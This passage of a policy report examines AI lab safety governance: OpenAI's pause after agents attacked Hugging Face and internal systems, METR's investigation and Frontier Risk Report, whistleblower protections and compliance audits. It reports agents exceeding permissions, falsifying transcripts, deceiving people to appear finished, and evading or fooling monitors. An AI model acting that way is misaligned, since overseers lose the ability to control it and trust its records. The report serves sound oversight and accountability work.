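One reading of these events is that the Critical rule worked as intended. OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, 25 days before it confirmed the rating. It told the public within about a day, and a White House official said the company had informed the government voluntarily. It kept its largest training run on hold for at least ten days after disclosing the hold, and released Astra only after declaring the safeguards sufficient. Forlini said the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its AI development because of safety concerns.

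There is also some evidence that the safeguards worked. After the breach, OpenAI built a simulated test in which a model could attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the public product's safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

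The other reading is that the rule took effect only after the dangerous ability existed. OpenAI required the strictest protections for the work only after training Astra to a level that might be Critical. The biggest improvements in OpenAI's research security followed an accident, without which Astra might have reached the same level on less secure systems. The prototype had done serious damage without being rated Critical.

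Critics can also point out that OpenAI applied "halt further development" narrowly, continuing smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls while the largest run was on hold. It had good reason to continue, since it needed some of that work to find out whether its safeguards were adequate. But it was also still rewriting its framework, and its announcements don't give a date for when it finished specifying what a Critical model required, so outsiders can't check whether all the Astra work that continued after 7 August met the condition for resuming development.

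The first reading is more convincing for the release, because OpenAI delayed the launch and strengthened its protections before the public could use the model. The second fits the evidence better for training and internal use, because the rule gave little protection while the ability was developing, even though OpenAI appears to have followed it from the day it made the determination.

One of OpenAI's changes addresses this weakness by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests involving tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. The company can often tell from a model's size and its scores on ordinary tests that it will meet that threshold, so the monitors can be running before anyone tests for dangerous skills. Staff might still underestimate a small model that turns out to be unusually good at hacking.

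Anthropic's position in August, as Axios reported it, was that its guardrails already prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That may be true, but Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests. Outsiders would need the company's internal records to know whether those guardrails were running at the time.

### What METR could examine at OpenAI

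After the breach, OpenAI let outsiders study some of its internal records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators were two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

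The investigation covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test encouraged them. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave out everything else, including whether the safeguards were effective, how far the agents had compromised the systems they attacked, and how well OpenAI investigated and repaired the damage.

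OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records METR read came from the last week of that period.

| Period (2026) | Main events | What METR examined |
|---|---|---|
| May to 25 June | First unauthorised behaviour, during training | Out of scope |
| 26 June to 6 July | First security alert; agents take over an internal server | In scope, but METR read very few records, and OpenAI's response was excluded |
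| 7 to 13 July | The tests resume and agents break into Hugging Face | Main subject |
| 14 to 20 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems; OpenAI discovers the breach | Out of scope |
| After 20 July | Pause, repairs and new safeguards | Out of scope |

The limits make sense for a short study of why the agents behaved as they did, but they mean that METR did not investigate whether OpenAI should have acted sooner or when each safeguard started working. The public account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR did not see the company's technical report before publication and was not responsible for confirming it.

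METR had unusually good access within its scope. It worked with about 1,300 unredacted transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back and supplied more, but most transcripts still lacked a small amount of the agent's activity and some seemed to stop early. METR could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems or run the prototype, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

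Even with these records, dating events was difficult. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct those times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they show that even an honest company's records can be unreliable evidence of the order of events during training if its models can alter them.

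METR also had to rely on AI to review the material, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and said it couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. According to a statement agreed with METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. One noted removal covers how OpenAI trained and used the prototype, which readers would need to know to judge what safeguards should have been in place. METR also disclosed that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stood by its findings.

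### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a broader check of internal models. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered February and March of that year. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models.

The report examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR split the problem into three parts:

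- **Ability.** METR used six sets of benchmark tests and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack its own systems. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.
- **Willingness.** METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.
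- **Opportunity.** METR studied how well the companies monitored their agents. Monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and people or models could disable or fool it.

Part of the evidence on opportunity came from the METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and the monitors would have caught them almost immediately if they could have read those notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought.

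METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The July breach supports much of this assessment. Hundreds of agents pursued a project that nobody had approved, and OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face for more than a week. Once it investigated, it shut the agents down within days. The breach wasn't a rogue deployment in the full sense, because OpenAI's staff had started the agents. The agents also behaved as METR had described. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from the 22% of tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

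Later evidence weakens one of the report's more reassuring findings. METR thought monitoring was likely to work because the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks. By September, OpenAI was reporting that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. A monitor that was adequate in March might therefore have been too weak for the next model, even if it was in place on time.

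METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a more promising way to find risks from misaligned models than assessing one model at its public release. The main advantage is that the assessment doesn't depend on a launch date. It can also cover the monitoring shared by all of a company's internal models, which a report on a single product may leave out.

Regular assessments still leave gaps. OpenAI began the training runs that led to the July prototype in May and June, after the period METR's report covered. With an assessment every six months, a company could train a model, use it and shut it down without METR ever seeing it. Shorter intervals would help, and so would requiring companies to tell the assessor whenever they start using a model more capable than any in the last report.

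### Models that never reach the public

A model like the prototype can fall outside most rules about timing. OpenAI never planned to release it, so no release would have triggered a system card or an outside test before launch. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the same period, but a company has no comparable occasion to invite testers for a model it keeps internal.

OpenAI's rule on internal use might not have covered the prototype either, because it applies only to "large-scale internal deployment". The prototype was a small deployment by number of users but a large one by number of agents. METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents across several models in the July tests, and most of the agents in the attack ran on the prototype. Such a rule should measure scale by the number of agents, or the computing power they use, because a handful of researchers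 can now run thousands of agents.

Even a company may struggle to keep track of its own internal models. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the prototype's family, but OpenAI found another saved version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. If finding every copy in use took more than a week after a major incident, an ordinary compliance check could easily miss one.

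An internal model can also affect the public indirectly. Developers sometimes use one model to generate training data for another. This process, called distillation, can pass on unwanted behaviour as well as skills. METR did not investigate whether the prototype had contributed to OpenAI's products in this way. OpenAI has since said that its tests of model behaviour will include models that it uses only internally or to generate training data for other models.

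A dated inventory would make these models easier to check. For each model, the company would record when training began, when staff or agents first used it, how much computing power that use took, which safeguards were running, and when the company last tested it for dangerous abilities. The company could timestamp each entry as it was made and show the inventory to an outside assessor without publishing it. The assessor could compare the inventory with records of how the company's chips were used. A large amount of unexplained computing would suggest that a model was missing from the inventory.

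## Whistleblower channels and protection

An inventory of internal models would stay inside the company, as sign-off records and monitoring logs do now. Outsiders can't demand such records, and they usually learn from a current or former employee that a safeguard was late. OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's unapproved tests of GPT-4 in India this way, and the public later did too, through Daniel Kokotajlo in June 2024. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the tests when they asked how OpenAI treats whistleblowers, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

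### What only staff can see

Official questions don't always get the information that insiders have. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, asked Anthropic about incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs or told him how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment where it was supposed to stay. Anthropic may have had security reasons for keeping the logs private, but some of its staff could presumably have answered the question about containers.

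Staff also know what company leaders had been told before making a decision. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. This account is third-hand. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI in which Casar and 19 other House Democrats cited a *New York Times* report of the warnings. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

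OpenAI has admitted that its monitors did not run on the hacking tests, which could have been an oversight. But if the account is accurate, the warnings mean that executives knew about a gap in monitoring and put the schedule first. A log showing that a monitor was off would not show that someone had asked for it to be on.

One employee rarely sees every relevant date. The engineer who switches on a filter knows when it started, but may not know when the company made its determination or whether an officer had approved a substitute in the meantime. A whistleblower's report is therefore best treated as a reason to inspect the records and a guide to which ones to inspect.

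### The 2024 exit agreements

A company can still pressure former employees to stay silent, even though it can no longer fire them. It emerged in 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and could take back their equity if they refused. One of them, Kokotajlo, refused to sign a lifelong agreement of this kind and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

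In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

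The signatories also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. In 2024, for example, a company that missed a safeguard deadline in its own safety framework had broken a promise, but usually not a law, so an employee who reported it to the government might have had no protection.

### Reporting to the person who signed off

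Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is practical because the officer knows the policy well, can quickly find out whether the company had approved interim measures, and has enough authority to get a problem fixed.

Under the 2025 policy, the officer who investigated employees' reports also decided, together with the chief executive, whether the safeguards were sufficient. When an employee reported that a model had gone into use too early, even an honest officer would often have been reviewing their own decision. Employees who expected a defensive answer might not have bothered to report.

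Anonymity offers limited protection because the content of a report can identify its author. If only eight people can see when a monitor was switched on, a report that gives the exact time has at most eight likely authors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's 2025 law, warns that companies will probably be able to work out who sent many internal reports, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

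California now requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous channel for whistleblower reports. Developers must update the whistleblower every month, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a whistleblower accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person.

This exception covers the quarterly sharing of reports, but it doesn't stop an executive who might be accused from running the channel. The law requires only that the process be "reasonable", and LawAI thinks employees may stay silent if the channel is run by such an executive or by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company. A company could avoid this by sending each report to the officer and, at the same time, to someone who had no part in the decision. That person could be a member of the Long-Term Benefit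 Trust at Anthropic, or the chair of the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI.

### Following a report under California's law

The invented company from earlier shows how a report might proceed. It made its determination on day 28, its safeguards started working on day 38, and it released the model on day 45. Suppose an engineer notices on day 30 that colleagues are still running hundreds of agents on the model with no monitor.

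1. **What the engineer sees.** The usage log shows agents running on days 29 and 30, the monitoring system has no record of them, and a memo dated day 28 contains the determination. Together these give the order of events.
2. **Whom the engineer may tell.** The engineer can go to a manager, to a colleague with authority to investigate, or directly to the state attorney general or a federal authority. California doesn't require employees to try the internal channel first.
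3. **Who investigates.** The company investigates an internal report itself. The attorney general can investigate an outside report and sue if the company has broken the law.
4. **What protects the engineer.** The company may not retaliate, and the engineer can sue if it does.

The internal deadlines fall too late to stop this release. If the engineer uses the anonymous channel on day 30, the first monthly update could arrive around day 60, two weeks after the launch on day 45. The directors might not see the report until about day 120. A company can move faster than the law requires, but an employee who wants action before the launch would do better to go straight to someone who can stop the work.

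An outside report might reach someone more independent, but the public may hear little about it. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary that combines and anonymizes the reports, so readers may learn that someone reported a late safeguard but not which company or model it concerned.

If the company fires the engineer, the engineer has to show only that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the firing would frighten other employees into silence.

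The state's penalty for retaliation is small, at up to $10,000 per violation according to LawAI. The smallest company that counts as a large developer, with annual revenue of just over $500 million, takes in that much in about ten minutes. The threat of an employee lawsuit for damages and legal fees is a better deterrent.

### Who has protection, and for what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, added to an older state law that protects employees who report illegal acts. Together the two laws protect reports of danger and reports of violations, on different terms:

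| | Report of a danger | Report of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | "Covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee |
| What the person must have reasonable cause to believe | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | The company has broken the law, for example by not following its own published framework |
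| How serious it must be | A risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No minimum |
| Whom the person may tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |

The danger must also be of a listed kind, meaning that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however large it is.

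LawAI considers it unclear who counts as a covered employee. A broad reading might include anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would include only part of the safety team. This uncertainty matters less than it first appears when a safeguard is put in place late, because an engineer outside the safety team can still report a violation.

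Contractors have no protection under either law, although companies often hire them to attack models and test safeguards. An earlier version of SB 53 covered them, but the California Legislature removed them in late amendments. New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors, and it protects reports of a serious danger to even one person, according to LawAI.

SB 53 also doesn't explicitly protect employees who go to the press, even in an emergency. The 2024 letter had asked companies to tolerate going to the press as a last resort. LawAI doubts that the term "federal authority" in SB 53 includes members of Congress, so the law might not protect an Anthropic employee who gave Casar the logs he had asked for.

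An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. Someone who sincerely reports a vague suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if their name comes out and their employer retaliates.

### Would a late safeguard that harmed nobody qualify?

In California, employees can often report a company's failure to have a safeguard in place on time as a violation. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty when they don't, even if no one was harmed. An employee who reasonably believes that the company took a step before its framework allowed it can report that, even if the safeguard has since started working and nothing went wrong.

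Reporting the same delay as a danger would be much harder. SB 53 requires the company's activities to "pose" a danger, in the present tense, though the harm need not have happened. In the invented case, an employee reporting on day 35 could argue that the model was dangerous then. By day 40 the safeguards were working, so the employee might be able to report only the violation.

If a deadline appears only in a voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, missing it doesn't violate SB 53. To be protected, an employee who reports the missed deadline would have to show a catastrophic danger or find some other violation.

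SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company announced that all its safeguards were working on launch day, but an important one didn't start until a week later. An employee could report the false announcement even if only a voluntary policy required the safeguards to be ready by launch.

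Disputed wording makes an employee's position less certain but doesn't remove the protection, because the employee only needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an OpenAI employee who read the framework as the Midas Project did would have had a respectable argument. It would have been less clear whether the law required OpenAI to follow that particular framework.

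The employees who warned executives before the Hugging Face breach used a protected way to report. But it would have been difficult to show in advance that poor monitoring during tests created a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the breach caused nothing on that scale. Their protection under SB 53 would probably have depended on whether OpenAI's legally binding framework at the time included a commitment to monitor tests.

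### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced with five other senators from both parties in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report concerns to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone with authority inside the company.

The bill covers violations of federal law, failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public or national security, and security lapses that could allow someone to steal advanced AI technology. A danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths to qualify. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill's standard considerably broader than California's, and for reports of danger it is. But California's law is sometimes broader when a safeguard was late and nobody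 was harmed, because missing a deadline in a company's framework can violate California's law without violating federal law.

| What was late | California's SB 53 | The federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights, required by the company's legal framework | Covered as a violation | Covered if the lapse could have allowed theft |
| A misuse filter, required by the legal framework | Covered as a violation | Covered only if the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
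| A misuse filter, promised only in a voluntary policy | Covered only if the danger was catastrophic or the company misled the public | Same as above |
| The safety report due at release | Covered as a violation | Probably not covered |

This table applies the wording of the two texts, and a court could read them differently.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back and double the lost pay. Companies could not use a contract to take these rights away. This would have partly limited OpenAI's old exit agreements. A former employee could have gone to Congress whatever they had signed, but the bill would not have protected them for criticising the company in a newspaper.

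By June 2026, the bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to a committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

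Protection from being fired may not be enough when speaking up costs so much. A bill before New York City Council would give whistleblowers part of any fines the city recovered from AI companies after their reports, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Such awards would have to be large to change many minds. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even a whistleblower who received the full penalty for one violation would get about half of what Kokotajlo put at risk.

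### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned about through their work. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, and it extends to family members. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not extend to family members. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the public is in imminent danger. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself.

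In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously. The office can send whistleblowers follow-up questions without learning who they are. This would be useful for reports about when safeguards were put in place, because an investigator will often need to ask where a date came from.

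The EU's whistleblower directive could protect an employee who reports a late safeguard, even if the delay harmed nobody. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models against theft, and a company can fail to do so without causing an accident. But missing a date in its own framework doesn't automatically break the Act, so the employee would need reasonable grounds to think that the delay breached the company's legal duties. It is also uncertain how much the directive could protect someone who works in San Francisco, since each EU country enforces it through its own law.

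### The October 2026 dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigators. The three published a letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day.

They gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

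| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

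Korbak said he was given the reason for his firing orally, not in writing (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni's and Wang's accounts come partly from an opinion article that is strongly critical of OpenAI (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). In their letter, Korbak, Balesni and Wang denied leaking concerns about how hard it was to monitor Astra. They wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and they worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

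OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the details.

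Later reports suggested a more specific reason. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three maintain that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

This detail can support either side. Greenblatt had worked on METR's investigation, so Korbak had an obvious professional reason to be in touch with him. But a company that shares secrets with an outside investigator has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell that person, which disappearing messages prevent. They may also make it impossible for the three to prove their conversations were harmless.

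No public evidence settles which account is right, and both could be partly true. Staff can break a confidentiality rule that managers rarely enforce, and managers can choose to enforce it because those staff have become inconvenient. Turner and colleagues stress that OpenAI fired the three two days after it signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators. The timing was embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of motive. That week would have been a poor time for OpenAI to end its work with METR, and in November the company included METR in its on-site assessments, which also answers one of the fears in the letter.

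The fear of speaking up is harder to check, because employees who stay silent leave no record of it. If employees think there is even a modest chance that OpenAI fired the three for contact with evaluators, their safest course is to tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce that fear by explaining which rules the three broke, though it might have to reveal private information about them.

Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. When a company gives a reason unrelated to safety, outsiders usually can't tell whether it is the real one.

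A court applying SB 53 could look more closely at the October firings, but the three researchers might have trouble challenging them under that law. METR and Redwood Research are not government authorities, so telling them about a danger is not a protected report. The federal bill would not protect it either. The researchers would have a better case if they had also warned managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation, and could show that those warnings probably contributed to the firings. OpenAI would then have to produce the clear evidence that it has not given the public.

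On 29 October, Casar and the other House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They set a 13 November deadline for a reply.

A general promise would not settle what employees may tell an evaluator whom the company has invited in. Before each assessment, OpenAI could list in writing the subjects that staff may discuss freely, including the dates of determinations and safeguards, and the few that need approval. It could also provide a channel that keeps a copy of every message. Employees would then know when they were breaking a rule, and the company would find it harder to invent a breach afterwards. Evaluators would also need protection, because SB 53 does not cover an organisation like METR, which takes no payment from the company it investigates,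 and the federal bill probably does not either.

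## Independent compliance reviews and audits

An outside reviewer with access to a company's records could check every launch against the company's rules, even if no one had complained, while a whistleblower can report only what they happened to see. These reviews are still new for frontier developers, but Illinois will require them from 2028, and six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

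### Compliance, adequacy and evaluation

People use "audit" loosely for checks that answer different questions. A compliance review establishes whether a company followed its own framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough to control the risk. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold up. The invented company that tested its model every 28 days shows what each could find:

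| Check | Question that only this check answers | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Did the company do what it promised, in the order it promised? | Staff used the model for ten days after the determination without the required safeguards |
| Adequacy review | Would the company's rules control the risk if it followed them? | A 28-day interval between tests is too long |
| Model evaluation | What can this model do, and can people get past its safeguards? | An expert can defeat the filter in six hours |

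A company can easily pass a compliance review if its framework is weak, or fail over a minor lapse if its framework is strict. A claim of being "independently reviewed" therefore means little unless the company also says what kind of review it commissioned.

Homewood and colleagues use "review" for checks against rules a company sets for itself and "audit" for checks against the law. Audits also tend to be more formal and to give outsiders more assurance.

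### Six choices in designing a review

Homewood and colleagues divide the design of a compliance review into six questions, and offer three versions of the answers:

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts it? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several specialists |
| What information do they use? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
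| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; key stakeholders get a summary | A summary; key stakeholders get detailed results |
| What happens if the company fails? | Nothing has to wait | Some steps wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some steps wait until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
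| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) appear in every version because they have long experience with compliance work and handling secrets, though they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the technology well but had not done compliance reviews when the paper appeared. Pairing the two makes sense for checking whether safeguards were in place on time. An accountant can match a signature to a system log, but it takes someone who understands how people attack filters to judge whether a filter was strong enough to count as a safeguard.

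The choice of information largely determines whether a review can establish that a safeguard came first:

| Kind of information | Examples | What it reveals about a safeguard | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published policies, organisation charts, board minutes | What the rule was and who was responsible | Public to medium |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | Whether someone recorded a decision to switch it on | Low to medium |
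| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, watching staff carry out a task | Whether people followed the procedure in practice | Low to high |
| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, test results | Whether it ran, and when | Mostly high |

A minimalist review would show that the company had promised a filter and put someone in charge of it, but not when the filter started. In the more ambitious version, the reviewer also examines approvals and interviews staff. This could expose a missing sign-off, but the reviewer would still rely on what staff remember or wrote down. Only the comprehensive version includes system logs. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage the minimalist or the more ambitious version for their first review, so early reviews may not settle disputes about when safeguards started.

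Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could decide beforehand which steps it would delay after a failed review, which would make the threat of delay more credible. But they would also let the company choose which of the reviewer's findings it accepts, so a company under pressure to launch could dispute a finding that would delay the release.

### Annual reviews and frequent launches

Even the comprehensive version includes only one review a year, because Homewood and colleagues doubt that more frequent reviews would justify their cost. Within four weeks in September 2026, OpenAI released Astra and added two smaller models and a new kind of agent to its system card. A company that launches something every four weeks would launch 13 times between annual reviews.

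An annual reviewer can review all 13 launches if the company has kept good records. But a launch will wait six months for its review on average, which is too late to stop the release. By then, staff may have left the company or forgotten why they made an exception. If the reviewer has time to examine only three randomly chosen launches, and one of the 13 had a late safeguard, the chance of finding it is 3 in 13, or 23%.

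Another problem with a predictable schedule is that employees may follow procedures more carefully when they know a review is coming. Reviewing each launch as it happens would make use of this tendency, because staff would be most careful just before a release. Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist such reviews because they could delay launches, and warn that the burden would be heavy for a company with many models. In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated checks for settings that can change daily.

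The check at launch could be short if it covered only the order of events. An auditor who already knew the company's systems could confirm that the required records existed, had the right dates and referred to the right model. The auditor could leave harder questions about quality for the annual review.

### Four levels of assurance

The value of a clean result depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers:

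| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
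| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor could usually report only the company's claim that a filter was running on launch day. AAL-2 is probably the lowest level at which an auditor could confirm the date, by comparing system logs with approvals and staff interviews. The auditor would still have to assume that nobody had forged the logs, though independent timestamps would make that assumption safer. Only AAL-4 would be enough against a company determined to deceive its auditor.

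Most of the known lapses did not involve forged records. OpenAI's monitors did not cover its hacking tests, and Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late. An AAL-2 auditor with access to the relevant logs could have found either lapse, so developers can invite auditors to check dates without waiting for the two highest levels.

### Turning a promise into controls

A promise of "safeguards before release" is too general for an auditor to test. Homewood and colleagues recommend breaking such a promise into controls, which are specific procedures or technical measures that the auditor can mark as present or absent. In their example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after release, and the controls include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing possible threats every quarter.

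The same method could produce these controls for a model that needs safeguards against misuse before release:

| Control | Record | Owner | Date to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company decides whether the model has reached a threshold | Signed determination, with test results | Head of evaluations | When the results arrived and when the company made the determination | No determination, or results left unread for weeks |
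| The filter covers every route to the model | List of routes, traffic counts and filter logs | Head of engineering | When the filter first screened traffic on each route | A route with traffic but no filter records |
| Testers attack the filter on the version due for release | Test report that identifies the version | Head of red-teaming | When the tests ended | A different version, or tests that ended after launch |
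| An authorised person approves the release | Sign-off, with the reports that person read | Responsible executive | Time of approval | Approval before the test report existed |
| Someone independent approves any exception | Register of exceptions | Board committee | Time of approval | A missing safeguard with no entry |
| Nobody outside gets access early | Access log | Head of operations | First use by someone the company had not individually chosen | Use before the sign-off |

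The auditor would start with the access log to find the first outside use, because the safeguards had to be ready by then. That date may be earlier than the one in the press release. The auditor would then work backwards through the sign-off, the test report and the filter logs, checking that each refers to the same version of the model.

The hypothetical company had its safeguards working before release, so it would pass if its other records were in order. Its promise about internal use would need separate controls that set the deadline at the first day of large-scale internal use instead of the launch, and the company would fail those.

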